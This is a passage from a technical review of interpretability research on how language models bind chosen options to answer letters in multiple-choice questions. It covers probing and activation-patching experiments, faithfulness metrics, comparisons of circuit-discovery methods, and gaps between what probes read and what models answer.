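Mueller and colleagues copied states at the last position and at the right option's label. In some tests they copied the whole state, and in others only a subspace found by distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions so that copying the state along them produces the answers the hypothesis predicts. They used the color questions and ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, and dropped every question the model got wrong in either version. The table shows the percentage of tests in which the model gave the predicted answer, averaged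 over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Questions | Model | Place, whole state | Place, trained subspace | Letter, trained subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | Gemma 2 2B | 44 (77) | 77 (93) | 95 (97) |
| Colors | Llama 3.1 8B | 46 (68) | 77 (91) | 94 (100) |
| Colors | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 49 (99) | 78 (100) | 86 (95) |
| ARC Easy | Gemma 2 2B | 43 (74) | 76 (88) | 88 (94) |
| ARC Easy | Llama 3.1 8B | 47 (72) | 74 (84) | 88 (99) |

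These scores are hard to interpret because they average over three kinds of counterfactual prompt, which move the right option, change the letters, or do both. A patch that does nothing passes the test for the place when only the letters change, because the right option hasn't moved. A patch that carries over the finished letter also passes when only the option moves. Either patch would score about 33% without any ordering ID, and the whole-state averages aren't far above that.

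The results at the best layers are much more convincing. Copying Qwen's whole state at one layer produces the predicted answer 99% of the time, which is hard to explain unless that state contains the chosen option's position but not yet its letter. The trained subspaces score well in every row. They are somewhat weaker evidence because the method searches for directions that make the hypothesis come true, though those directions have to work on new questions.

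In Gemma, Mueller and colleagues found the ordering ID first at the correct option's label, in the middle layers, and then at the last position. The model's state at a label can't depend on the text after it, so the ID there presumably marks only that label's own place in the list. At the last position, it marks the place of the chosen option. This fits the Chinchilla account, in which the keys at the labels and the query at the last position share a code.

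The researchers excluded wrong answers, so the hypothesis describes only how the models succeed. Random letters lowered accuracy on the color questions from 100% to 70% for Gemma and from 100% to 52% for Qwen, but only from 92% to 90% for Llama. On ARC Easy, they lowered Qwen's accuracy from 73% to 26%. Using the numbers 1 to 4 as labels lowered accuracy much less. The smaller models evidently have trouble looking up unfamiliar labels, but the experiments don't show what goes wrong when they fail.

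### Other ways to find the label

Finding the letter that belongs to "Canberra" is a case of a more general task. A model that reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" has to bind each person to a food so that it can later answer "Who loves pie?". Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, distinguish three ways to retrieve the answer:

- The positional mechanism finds that the pie is in the second pair and retrieves the person in that pair.
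- The lexical mechanism uses "pie" itself to find the person bound to it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the token "Ann".

They patched nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters with prompts on which the three mechanisms predict different answers. Earlier studies had found that position explained models' behavior when the list had two or three pairs. With 20 pairs, position dominated only at the start and end of the list. In the middle, the positional signal spread over neighboring pairs and accounted for only about 20% of the answers in Gemma 2 2B, and the other two mechanisms partly compensated. A mathematical model with all three mechanisms reproduced Gemma's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version with only a sharp positional mechanism scored 0.44, slightly worse than a uniform guess.

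A four-option question is close in length to the short lists on which position works well. Its letters also come before the option texts, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that the lexical mechanism can't work when the item to retrieve comes first, because a later item can't affect the representation of an earlier one. That leaves position or a direct pointer to the letter. The salmon prompts can distinguish the two, since a pointer to F would match nothing in a prompt whose labels are A to D. An answer of C is therefore evidence for position. The balance may shift for longer lists, which could be tested using Mueller and colleagues' versions of the color questions with up to ten options.

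The balance also depends on the model's design. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, ran the same kind of experiment on 22 open models with lists of 20 items. Thirteen of the models apply rotary position encoding, a common way to represent where tokens are, in every layer. In all 13, position was the most common of the three mechanisms, and its share ranged from 37% in Llama 3.1 8B to 65% in Qwen 2.5 72B. The other nine, including Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, vary the encoding between layers, and in all of them one of the other two mechanisms was the most common. In Gemma 4 2B, the positional share was 22%.

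Those 22 models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models trained with the same settings. Removing the position encoding from the layers that attend to the whole text roughly halved the ratio of positional to non-positional retrieval. Training data may matter too. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that models trained only on text mainly used position to bind items, while those also trained on images mainly matched content.

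Nearly all the direct evidence for ordering IDs in multiple-choice questions comes from models in the first group, such as Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Newer designs may rely more on a direct pointer to the letter, but this is only a prediction, because none of these list experiments used lettered answer options.

### Where the circuit begins

Lieberum and colleagues explicitly left out how Chinchilla retrieves the knowledge it needs. They also tested it on questions that require no knowledge, such as which of four options matches a given word fragment, and found that it used largely the same components. Wiegreffe and colleagues' color questions also contain their own answers, and Olmo processed them in the same layers as MMLU questions. In Mueller and colleagues' hypothesis, the position of the right option is an input to the lookup. These studies explain how a model gets from a chosen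 option to a letter. A patch along that route can change B to C without altering anything the model has computed about Australia.

The content gatherers, the earliest part of the Chinchilla circuit, already attend to the right option, so the model must distinguish "Canberra" from "Sydney" before or while they act. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that a content gatherer's query is a compressed version of the question and matches the option whose text fits best, but they didn't test this. Wong and colleagues have since found evidence that models choose an option before they bind it to a letter.

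## When does the model choose an option, and in what form?

A model that gets the Australia question right might favor Canberra as soon as it has read that option, after it has read all four, or only when it reaches the answer cue. It might also represent the choice in different forms, such as "the second option" or "the letter B". Most patching experiments on answer letters look only at the last position, so they could miss a choice the model made earlier. Wong and colleagues therefore looked at several points in the prompt.

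The experiments used two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 28 layers and Qwen3-8B with 36. The questions were the 2,365 four-option items in ARC Easy and 100 color questions, such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" The color questions didn't name the objects, so a model couldn't answer from what it had learned in training about their usual colors. Each option was on its own line, with its letter in parentheses, and every prompt ended in "Answer: (".

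### Where probes can read the choice

The first probes read the state at the line break after each option. A probe gives each state r a score, w · r + b, where w is a direction it learned from ARC Easy questions and b is a constant. It picks the option with the highest score. The picks were poor in early layers, improved through the middle layers and stayed good through the last layer. The researchers then applied the same probes to the color questions without retraining them. The right color always got the highest score from layer 12 on in Llama and layer 20 on in Qwen.

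ARC Easy is a better test of correctness than the color task, where the right color is the only option the question mentions. But the paper sometimes describes the probes' target as the correct option and sometimes as the option the model selects. These are the same whenever the model answers correctly, so the results don't show which one the score follows when the model is wrong.

Later tokens also carry information about this evaluation. On the color questions, the state at a label such as C differed depending on whether the option just before it was correct, most clearly in the middle layers. Lieberum and colleagues had suspected a similar effect in Chinchilla.

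Wong and colleagues next trained a four-way probe to identify the right option from a single state, either at the line break after the last option or at one of the tokens in "Answer: (". The probe's accuracy was already high in the middle layers at the line break, but at the "Answer: (" tokens it stayed low until the later layers and then rose sharply.

In ordinary prompts the second option is always B, so a probe that outputs "B" may be reading the place or the letter. To separate the two, the researchers shuffled the letters, left the options in their original order and ran the probes without retraining. The Australia question might become:

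> What is the capital of Australia? (C) Sydney (A) Canberra (D) Melbourne (B) Perth. Answer: (

Canberra is still second, but its letter is now A. A state that encodes the place should make the probe output B, and one that encodes the letter should make it output A. At the line break after the last option, the probe followed the place in the middle layers and did badly at predicting the letter in every layer. Near the end of the prompt the pattern reversed. In the late layers there, the probe predicted the new letter almost perfectly and no longer followed the place. (If the shuffle is uniform, the right option keeps its usual letter a quarter of the time, so even a perfect reader of places would match the letter only as often as a blind guess.)

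Wong and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage account. The model picks a winner "in content space" soon after it has read the options, and binds that winner to a letter when it is about to answer. "Content" is slightly misleading, because the probe distinguishes only four positions in the list. It seems to read an ordering ID, and the test doesn't show that the same state also represents the word "Canberra".

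### Whether the model uses the early signal

A probe's success early in the prompt doesn't show that the model has decided by then, because later steps might ignore or overturn what the probe reads. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, counting a model as committed only from the point where its preferred answer is the one it eventually gives, leads by a set margin and stays the same until the model starts to state it. By that definition, a model can commit early to a wrong answer. The accuracies in the probing experiments are averages over questions, so they don't show how often the model switches away from an answer it preferred early on.

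Wong and colleagues' patching experiments bear on this more directly. They made counterfactual prompts by swapping either two options' letters or two options' texts, and copied parts of the original run's states into the counterfactual run. They measured the effect by what they call faithfulness:

faithfulness = (z_patched − z_counterfactual) / (z_original − z_counterfactual)

Each z is one run's logit for the letter that was correct in the original prompt. If that logit is 5 in the original run, 1 in the counterfactual run and 4 after the patch, faithfulness is 0.75. A patch with no effect scores 0, and one that restores the original logit scores 1. Because faithfulness depends on only one letter's logit, a high score doesn't guarantee that the model's answer changed.

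They first patched the winner subspace, the few directions that the four-way probe reads. This had almost no effect at the line break after the last option, where the probe had done so well, or at the word "Answer". Faithfulness rose sharply only at the final "(", where it sometimes exceeded 1.

Swapping two options' letters can't show whether the model relies on a code for an option's place. Canberra is still second, so the code is the same in both prompts and copying it changes nothing. When the two options' texts trade places, the code differs, and copying it should shift the answer back toward the original letter if the model relies on it, but it barely did. The model may read the same information from other tokens, or along directions that the probe didn't find. Still, the experiment gives no causal support to the idea that the model chooses an option at that line break and uses that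 choice later to answer.

The scores at the individual options did affect the answer. Here the researchers changed only the state's component along w, the direction of the first probes, at the line breaks after the two swapped options. They could match these line breaks across the two prompts by option content or by letter. For comparison, they also copied the whole state. The table shows the faithfulness of each patch.

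| What the counterfactual prompt swaps | States matched by | Llama, one direction | Llama, whole state | Qwen, one direction | Qwen, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Content | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Letters | Letter | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Options' texts | Content | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Options' texts | Letter | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

The single direction works when the researchers match states by letter and fails when they match by content. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the correctness score is tied to the letter. But a score that means only "this option is right", whatever its letter, would produce the same contrast. Suppose Sydney and Canberra swap letters, so that the list begins "(B) Sydney (A) Canberra", and the patch is meant to restore the original answer, B. Matching by content gives Canberra the score it had in the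 original prompt. Its score was already high, because Canberra is right in both prompts, so the patch changes little. Matching by letter gives Canberra's high score to Sydney, which now has the letter B, and Sydney's low score to Canberra. If the model relies on these scores, it should now favor Sydney and raise the logit of B.

On this reading, the 0.87 is evidence that Llama uses the marks it leaves at the options, but we can conclude very little from the −0.01. The effect in Qwen is about half as large.

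Copying Canberra's whole state onto Canberra's own line, after the letters have moved, restores Llama's original logit completely (1.02). The prompts before the two line breaks differ only in their letters, so the copied states must carry letter information, and the model seems to answer from it. In Chinchilla, the correct letter heads instead read the letter from the label itself. When the texts trade places and the researchers match by letter, copying Llama's whole state restores far less than changing one direction does (0.18 against 0.75). The researchers suggest that it restores less because the whole state clashes with the surrounding text.

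A weaker version of the two-stage account still holds. The models evaluate each option as they read it, and these evaluations affect the answer. The letter of the option they end up choosing becomes readable, and starts to control the output, only at the end of the prompt. Between these two stages, that option's position is readable, but the models might not compare the options and choose one until the last few tokens. The evidence comes from two small models and one prompt format, and the researchers caution that larger models, or models that reply with an explanation, may work differently.

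Experiments on errors similarly suggest that a feature inside a model can predict an error without causing it. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, studied Gemma 3 1B and 4B with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a hidden state as a small number of active "features" out of many thousands. Features at the last prompt token predicted moderately well whether the model would be wrong. Given one wrong and one right answer, a classifier using these features ranked the wrong one as more suspect about 72% of the time. The researchers then selected promising features and edited them one at a time in the question and the options. On questions the model had got wrong, 0.19% of these edits corrected the answer, compared with 0.06% of edits to randomly chosen features. Reordering the options could also change the direction of an edit's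 effect. Editing several features together might do more, since a single feature is a small part of the state.

### When the options come before the question

The LessWrong post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that marks on the options can't be the whole mechanism. It defines a correct answer feature as a direction whose value at the end of an option represents how right that option is. This value can depend only on the text up to that point, which sometimes isn't enough to tell whether the option is right. Suppose a question asks which of these hands would win at rock-paper-scissors, and the first option is rock. Rock wins if the second option is scissors and loses if it is paper, so no value at the end of the first option could be right in both cases.

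In that example, the model could still mark its choice after the last option, when it has read everything. Putting the question after the options rules this out as well. A model that reads "Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne, Perth" first can't mark Canberra as correct, because the question hasn't appeared yet and could be about Australia's capital or its largest city.

Some models still do well when the options come first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 91.8% on ARC Easy in this order, compared with 98.6% with the question first. For each order, the author listed the attention heads with the largest direct effects on the right letter, up to 80% of the total effect. The two lists were nearly identical, and the top heads had the same ranking. The same was true of two 3-billion-parameter Llama models on simpler questions, about the meaning of words or which option is a given word. With the options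 first, the heads can't be relying on correct answer features, so the author doubts that such features are the main mechanism in the usual order either.

The first half of this argument is sound, but the second half is weaker. Heads with large direct effects write the letter at the very end of the process, so a model could choose by one method when the question comes first and by another when it comes last, and pass both choices to the same heads. The author acknowledges this possibility, along with the restriction to Llama 3 models. The author also kept only pairs of model and question set with at least 90% accuracy in both orders, which leaves out the cases where the order makes a big difference. On another of the question sets, the same 70B model's accuracy fell from 80.8% with the question first to 44.4% with the options first.

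Experiments on an earlier stage of the process suggest that Llama does have two methods. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B Instruct lists such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and asked it to find the fruit. When the question came after the list, a small set of middle-layer "filter heads" selected the item. At the end of the prompt, each head's query encodes the selection criterion and matches the keys of the items that meet it. The researchers copied these queries from a prompt about fruit into a prompt that asked for a different category, such as a vehicle, from a different list. In 86% of cases, the model then ranked the fruit in the new list highest. Lieberum and colleagues had guessed that Chinchilla's content gatherers work in much the same way.

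Filter heads matter for lettered lists too. When the options were labeled a to f and the question came last, disabling 45 of them reduced accuracy to 0.4% on questions the model had answered correctly. Disabling 45 random heads had no effect. An accuracy of 0.4% is far below guessing, so the model may also have stopped answering with a letter.

When the question came first, copying the queries had almost no effect. The model seemed instead to flag each item as a match or not as it read it. To test this, the researchers replaced every item's states with states for the same word in a neutral text, which would contain no flag. Accuracy fell to 46% with the question first but stayed at 96% with the question last. They then planted a flag. They gave one item the states it had in a prompt where it was the right answer, and gave every other item states from prompts where it was wrong. They also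 replaced the states of the last two tokens with those from a prompt that asked yet another question. When these last-token states came from early layers, the model chose the flagged item, which answered neither the original question nor the one in that other prompt.

In the flag experiments, Sen Sharma and colleagues had the model answer with the item itself, not a letter. But Wong and colleagues' one-direction patch is much the same test on lettered options, and it supports the same conclusion in much smaller models. The two methods of choosing also overlap. When the researchers copied the filter heads' queries from question-first prompts into question-last prompts, the queries still worked in 40% of cases. The heads therefore carry some of the same information even when flags are available.

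Together, these experiments suggest that a model can choose an option in several ways but produces the letter in largely the same way each time. It can always match the options against the question at the end, and if the question comes first, it can also mark the options as it reads them. In the Llama models studied on LessWrong, nearly the same heads write the letter either way. This fits Wiegreffe and colleagues' finding that Olmo selects the letter in the same layers for different kinds of question. We therefore can't tell from the logit of B whether the model marked Canberra as it read the list or picked it out at the end.

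Accuracy without marks on the options varies. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on questions about a short passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage before the question and options. It was 54.5% with the passage after them, hardly better than with no passage, although the last position could still attend to the whole prompt. The models could repeat the options accurately in this order, so they still had access to them. Replacing the options' states in the middle and later layers with states from the passage-first prompt recovered 6.0 points. Listing the options again after the passage recovered 8.2 points.

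The researchers also kept the passage first but blocked the options' tokens from attending to it. Accuracy fell to 42.5%, lower than with the passage last, where those tokens can't attend to it either, so the blocking probably hurt accuracy in some other way too. Even so, the smaller models seem to depend heavily on evaluating the options as they process them, much more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama does on ARC Easy.

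Commercial models also answer more accurately when their option tokens can attend to the question. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek the same prompt twice, so that every option in the second copy came after the full question. On multiple-choice benchmarks, this raised accuracy more when the prompt listed the options before the question than when it listed them after. Padding the prompt to the same length with periods didn't help. Repetition made little difference when the models reasoned step by step, perhaps because their reasoning often begins by restating the question. These models date from early 2025 or before, and accuracy alone can't show whether they have anything like Llama's flags and filter heads.

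## What do experiments on letter logits leave out?

Most of what researchers know about how models answer multiple-choice questions comes from changing something inside a model and measuring how the letter logits change. Researchers have to choose how to combine the logits into a single score and which second prompt to use for comparison, and both choices limit what they can find.

### Raising one letter or all four

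To calculate direct effects in Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues treated the final scaling factor as fixed. Each component then adds this much to the logit of token t:

Δ_t = w_t · f / RMS

Here f is the component's output, w_t is the row of the unembedding matrix for token t, and RMS is the root-mean-square size of the final vector.

Δ_B means little by itself, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. It needs a baseline, which can be the average over the four letters or over all V tokens in the vocabulary:

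relative to the letters: Δ_B − (Δ_A + Δ_B + Δ_C + Δ_D) / 4

relative to the vocabulary: Δ_B − (Σ Δ_v) / V

Suppose that B is right and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Three invented components then have these effects on B:

| What the component adds | Raw effect | Relative to the letters | Relative to the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to each letter, 0 to other tokens | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 to B, −0.5 to A, C and D, 0 to other tokens | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
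| 1 to every token | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The first component vanishes when the letters are the baseline, but it still affects how likely the model is to answer with a letter at all. In the invented Australia case, where "The" had 83% of the probability, deleting this component would cut B's overall probability from 11.3% to 1.8% but leave its share among the letters at 67%. Deleting the second component would make A the top letter.

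Lieberum and colleagues used the letters as the baseline because they wanted to study how Chinchilla selects the right option, rather than how it comes to answer with a letter. They acknowledge that this baseline misses components that separate the four letters from the rest of the vocabulary, several of which they found while exploring. Using the vocabulary as the baseline captures these components but doesn't distinguish them from those that favor the right letter.

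The vocabulary baseline can also miss a large effect that comes from a single token. In the Australia case, a component that lowers only the logit of "The" by 3 would raise the probability of B from 11% to 54%. But it would change the average logit over 100,000 tokens by just 0.00003, so the effect wouldn't show up with either baseline.

Real models do have components like the first and third. In Olmo, the MLPs mostly raise the logits of all four letters together, and Wiegreffe and colleagues found that layer 31 raises the logits of all tokens. They also found that Olmo assigned nearly all the probability to its chosen letter when the prompt included three solved examples, but not when it included none, although accuracy was similar. A score that compares only the letters could miss much of the examples' effect.

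### Logits and probabilities

The effect of patching a component can look very different in logits and in probabilities. If patching adds 2 to B's logit, B's probability could rise from 0.2% to 1.5% in one case and from 12% to 50% in another. The logit change is the same, but judged by probability, the component looks about 30 times as important in the second case. Probabilities also hide large logit changes near certainty. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that going from 99% to 99.9999% takes a logit increase of 9.22.

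Probabilities can also hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Two attention heads are known to lower the score of the right name, Mary. By patching, they found both heads when they measured the difference between the two names' logits, but only one when they measured probability. In the altered prompt, the right name had an average probability of just 3%, so a harmful head couldn't lower that average by more than 3 percentage points. With a stronger alteration that left the right name at 0.05%, they found neither head using probability.

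Accuracy is an even cruder measure. When many components each contribute a little, using accuracy may attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to push the right answer into first place, according to Heimersheim and Nanda. They trust the logit difference most. For the Australia question this could be z_B − z_A, which is unaffected by anything that raises both letters' logits equally. Probabilities are still useful for checking whether a letter beats the rest of the vocabulary, so Wiegreffe and colleagues report both.

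### The faithfulness ratio

Wong and colleagues used a faithfulness ratio that divides the change a patch makes in one letter's logit by the full gap in that logit between the original and counterfactual runs. That logit would also rise if a patch raised the logits of all four letters. Zhang and Nanda apply the ratio to the logit difference instead.

Suppose z_B − z_A is 3 on the original Australia prompt and −3 after Sydney and Canberra swap places. If copying one head's output raises the difference from −3 to 1, the head's faithfulness is (1 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.67. But a patch that only removes the model's preference, so that A and B tie, scores (0 + 3) / 6 = 0.5 without adding any information about the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the individual logits too.

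The ratio can exceed 1 when a patch leaves out components that oppose the right answer. Suppose the 3 in the original run consists of +4 from a group of supporting heads and −1 from an opposing head, and both contributions change sign in the counterfactual run. Copying only the supporting heads gives 4 + 1 = 5, because the opposing head keeps its counterfactual value of +1. Faithfulness is then (5 + 3) / 6 = 1.33. Copying only the opposing head gives a faithfulness of −0.33. A score of 1.33 therefore doesn't mean that the supporting heads explain the model better than a set that scores 1.

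Mueller and colleagues address this by scoring circuits in two ways. A circuit is a set of components and connections that is supposed to carry out a task. One score increases with faithfulness, and the other measures how far faithfulness is from 1 in either direction, averaged over circuits of different sizes. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best method's average distance was 0.00 on arithmetic, 0.09 on the color questions, 0.11 on ARC Easy and 0.18 on the harder ARC Challenge, compared with about 0.74 for random circuits. The circuits for multiple-choice questions therefore reproduce the model much better than chance, but less exactly than those for arithmetic.

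### The counterfactual prompt defines the task

Patching can find only components whose output differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these can find where the model represents which leader it is, but not where it works out that the answer should be a country, since that is the same in both. Two different counterfactual prompts for the Australia question similarly test different things:

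| Prompt | Question | First two options | Right letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | What is the capital of Australia? | A. Sydney B. Canberra | B |
| Answer moved | What is the capital of Australia? | A. Canberra B. Sydney | A |
| Question changed | What is the largest city in Australia? | A. Sydney B. Canberra | A |

When two prompts differ only in the answer's position, the model needs the same fact for both. If an MLP recalls "Canberra" while processing the question, its output is identical in the two runs, so copying it from one to the other changes nothing, however essential it is. The runs differ in where Canberra is in the list and which letter it has, so this pair of prompts isolates symbol binding.

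When the question changes, the model has to recall a different fact, choose a different option and produce a different letter. A patch that changes B to A could act on any of these steps, so its effect alone can't distinguish recalling the fact from binding the chosen option to its letter. It helps to run a second pair of prompts in which the question stays the same and the correct answer moves to a different letter. A component that matters when the question changes but not when the answer moves probably acts before binding.

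Letter logits can reveal a difference in knowledge only if that difference leads to a different letter. Suppose an experiment tries to isolate knowledge by changing the question and swapping the options, so that B is right in both prompts. The letter logits should then be similar in both, and even a successful patch would leave the answer at B.

Wiegreffe and colleagues found that Olmo selects its letter in the same layers for MMLU as for color questions that state the answer. But they moved the answer and kept the question, so they couldn't have found layers that only recall facts. Lieberum and colleagues patched between different questions, which mixes knowledge and binding, but they mainly looked at components that write directly to the letter logits. Neither result shows that hard and easy questions use the same computation throughout.

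Small changes to the counterfactual prompt can affect which heads patching finds. When Zhang and Nanda altered the second "John" in their sentences, patching found one of the three heads known to copy the right name to the output. When they altered the first "John" and "Mary" instead, nearly every variant of patching found all three.

### Patching only the last token

Many experiments, including Wiegreffe and colleagues' main one, patch only the last position. If copying the layer 10 state at that position has no effect, the model may still have evaluated Canberra by then. The result could be stored at the end of the option until an attention head in a later layer moves it to the last position. The experiments on Llama's option tokens suggest that this happens.

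A successful patch at the last position can also be misleading. It can change the answer without showing where the model worked it out, because the copied state already reflects everything the earlier layers did in the other run. Lieberum and colleagues note that their method likewise finds only a cross-section of the circuit.

The direction of patching also matters. Suppose the model needs two signals to produce B, one for the right option's place and one for the label at that place. Restoring only one signal in the counterfactual run doesn't produce B, but corrupting either one in the original run breaks the answer. If two heads can each supply the same signal, restoring either one is enough, and corrupting only one does no harm. Sometimes a backup head becomes active only when the main one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the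 loss, which makes the main component look much less important than it is.

### Do different methods find the same circuit?

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two automated ways of finding circuits, EAP-IG and RelP. Both use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component, for all components at once. They applied both methods to five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, the color questions and both sets of ARC questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of attention heads and MLPs, then kept those selected in at least half of the examples.

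EAP-IG and RelP often found different circuits for the same task. Their circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Disabling a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit. For RelP, the difference was 5.4 points.

The results were reversed for individual MLP neurons. Disabling a task's own neurons did more damage than disabling another task's, by 29.4 points for EAP-IG and 26.8 for RelP. But the neurons that recurred across examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% and 78% for whole components. A circuit can therefore look stable or specific to its task depending on whether it is divided into whole components or neurons.

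These accuracy figures count an answer as right only if it is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. A model that stops answering with letters therefore looks the same as one that has lost the knowledge. For the ARC questions, Li and Subramani used counterfactual prompts that changed only the position of the answer, so those circuits should mostly reflect binding rather than science knowledge.

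Low overlap doesn't have to mean that the methods found different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small models on a task that only required copying a token. The circuits differed depending on how common the tokens were, but they worked about equally well on rare and common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method of testing mattered more, because keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 points.

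Studies done by hand vary as well. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same method. The evidence that a few late attention heads help select the letter is fairly strong, because it comes from separate studies of Chinchilla and Olmo. A list of the exact components involved deserves less confidence, especially if it comes from one method and one kind of counterfactual prompt.

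### Controls

Simple controls can prevent some wrong conclusions. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26% on MMLU when scored by answer letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% when scored by answer text. It also did no better than chance when the question only asked which option matched a word fragment. Its low letter score is therefore poor evidence that it knew nothing about the MMLU questions.

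Suppose that a patch raises the logit of B on the Australia question, and a researcher concludes that it carries the knowledge that Canberra is the capital. Each of these controls can rule out a rival explanation:

| Control | What should happen if the researcher is right | Rival explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted labels: give Canberra another letter but leave it second | The patch raises Canberra's new letter | The patch carries the letter B |
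| Permuted content: move Canberra to another place in the list | The patch raises the letter at Canberra's new place | The patch carries "second option" |
| Copying task: state in the prompt that Canberra is the capital | The patch matters much less | The patch helps with binding or the format, which copying also requires |
| Total probability on the letters, before and after the patch | The total stays about the same | The patch makes the model more likely to answer with a letter |
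| Text scoring: compare the probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney" | The patch favors "Canberra" | The patch affects only the choice of letter |
| Free-form replication: ask the question without options | The patch makes the model more likely to write "Canberra" | The patch works only when the model can choose from a list |

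## Does a wrong letter mean the model lacks the knowledge?

A model that answers A to the Australia question may still have the information that Canberra is the capital. It may be unable to handle lettered lists, or letter bias may have tipped a close choice toward A. The right answer may also be readable in its hidden states but have too little influence on the output.

### Failing at the format

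On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla does no better by letter than by guessing, while Lieberum and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% by letter and 65% by text. The larger model leads by 42 points by letter but only 33 by text, so some of the improvement in the letter score probably comes from learning to use the letters. The smaller model scored 32% by text, only 7 points above guessing, so its letter score hides only a modest amount of knowledge. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that small models fail because lettered questions are rare in their training text, not because the task is inherently hard.

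Wiegreffe and colleagues tested saved versions of the Olmo 7B base model on their color questions, which state the answer in the prompt, and found when in training the model learned the format. Accuracy rose from near guessing to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, even though the model still did poorly on harder benchmarks. Before that point, a wrong letter on MMLU is almost no evidence of what Olmo knows. Even at 100,000 steps, the right letter led the others by only a small margin, so a slight letter bias could still have changed many answers. The margin grew with further training.

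If a model fails a copying task like this, its wrong letters on other questions are poor evidence that it lacks the knowledge. If it passes, the format is a less likely explanation for its wrong letters.

### Two probes on one hidden state

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, looked for unexpressed answers in models that can handle the format. They trained two linear probes on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, one to predict the right option (the knowledge probe) and one to predict the option the model will choose (the prediction probe). They use "knowledge-prediction gap" for differences such as the model answering "Sydney" when the knowledge probe predicts "Canberra" from the same hidden state.

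To limit letter and position bias, they tried 32 prompt formats for each dataset, with different instructions and labels, and kept the one that gave the most balanced answers. They also presented each question with its options in several orders. The table shows each model's accuracy, how many points higher the knowledge probe scored, and how often the model and the probe picked the same option.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Probe's gain | Agreement | Qwen 2.5 7B accuracy | Probe's gain | Agreement |
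|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7% | +19.6 | 62.1% | 58.8% | +21.3 | 61.8% |
| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes) | 59.9% | +29.3 | 59.2% | 83.2% | +9.3 | 84.0% |
| BBQ-Religion (religious stereotypes) | 67.6% | +10.6 | 79.1% | 79.6% | +0.7 | 98.5% |
| GSM8k (arithmetic word problems) | 32.6% | +4.1 | 53.7% | 47.8% | +2.5 | 60.3% |
| MMLU Humanities | 58.6% | +3.4 | 77.9% | 59.9% | +2.6 | 78.5% |
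| MMLU STEM | 54.7% | +0.2 | 91.1% | 65.2% | +0.2 | 89.7% |

The gap is large for misconceptions and stereotypes and close to zero for science. On MMLU STEM, the models get 35–45% of the questions wrong, but a linear probe trained on the right answers picks the same answer as the model about 90% of the time. When the model's letter is wrong on these questions, a linear probe usually can't find a better answer in the last hidden state.

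Disagreement between the probe and the model isn't enough to show hidden knowledge. On GSM8k, the probe and Llama disagreed on 46% of the questions, but the probe was only 4.1 points more accurate, so many of its differing answers must have been wrong. For Qwen3 14B, the probe did worse than the model on the same dataset, at 56.6% against 63.5%. On TruthfulQA, the probe's advantage shrank as the Qwen3 models grew, from 22.2 points at 4 billion parameters to 14.2 at 14 billion and 9.6 at 32 billion.

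### Making the output follow the probe

Each probe's weights span a small subspace of the residual stream. Park and colleagues measured the angle between the two subspaces, from 0° (identical) to 90° (no shared direction). The average angle was 60–80° in the early and middle layers and rose to nearly 90° in the late layers, close to the 88.7° between two random subspaces. Across eight benchmarks, those with wider angles tended to show more disagreement between probe and model. The rank correlation was 0.98 for Llama and 0.62 for Qwen, though the Qwen result could be due to chance (p = 0.106).

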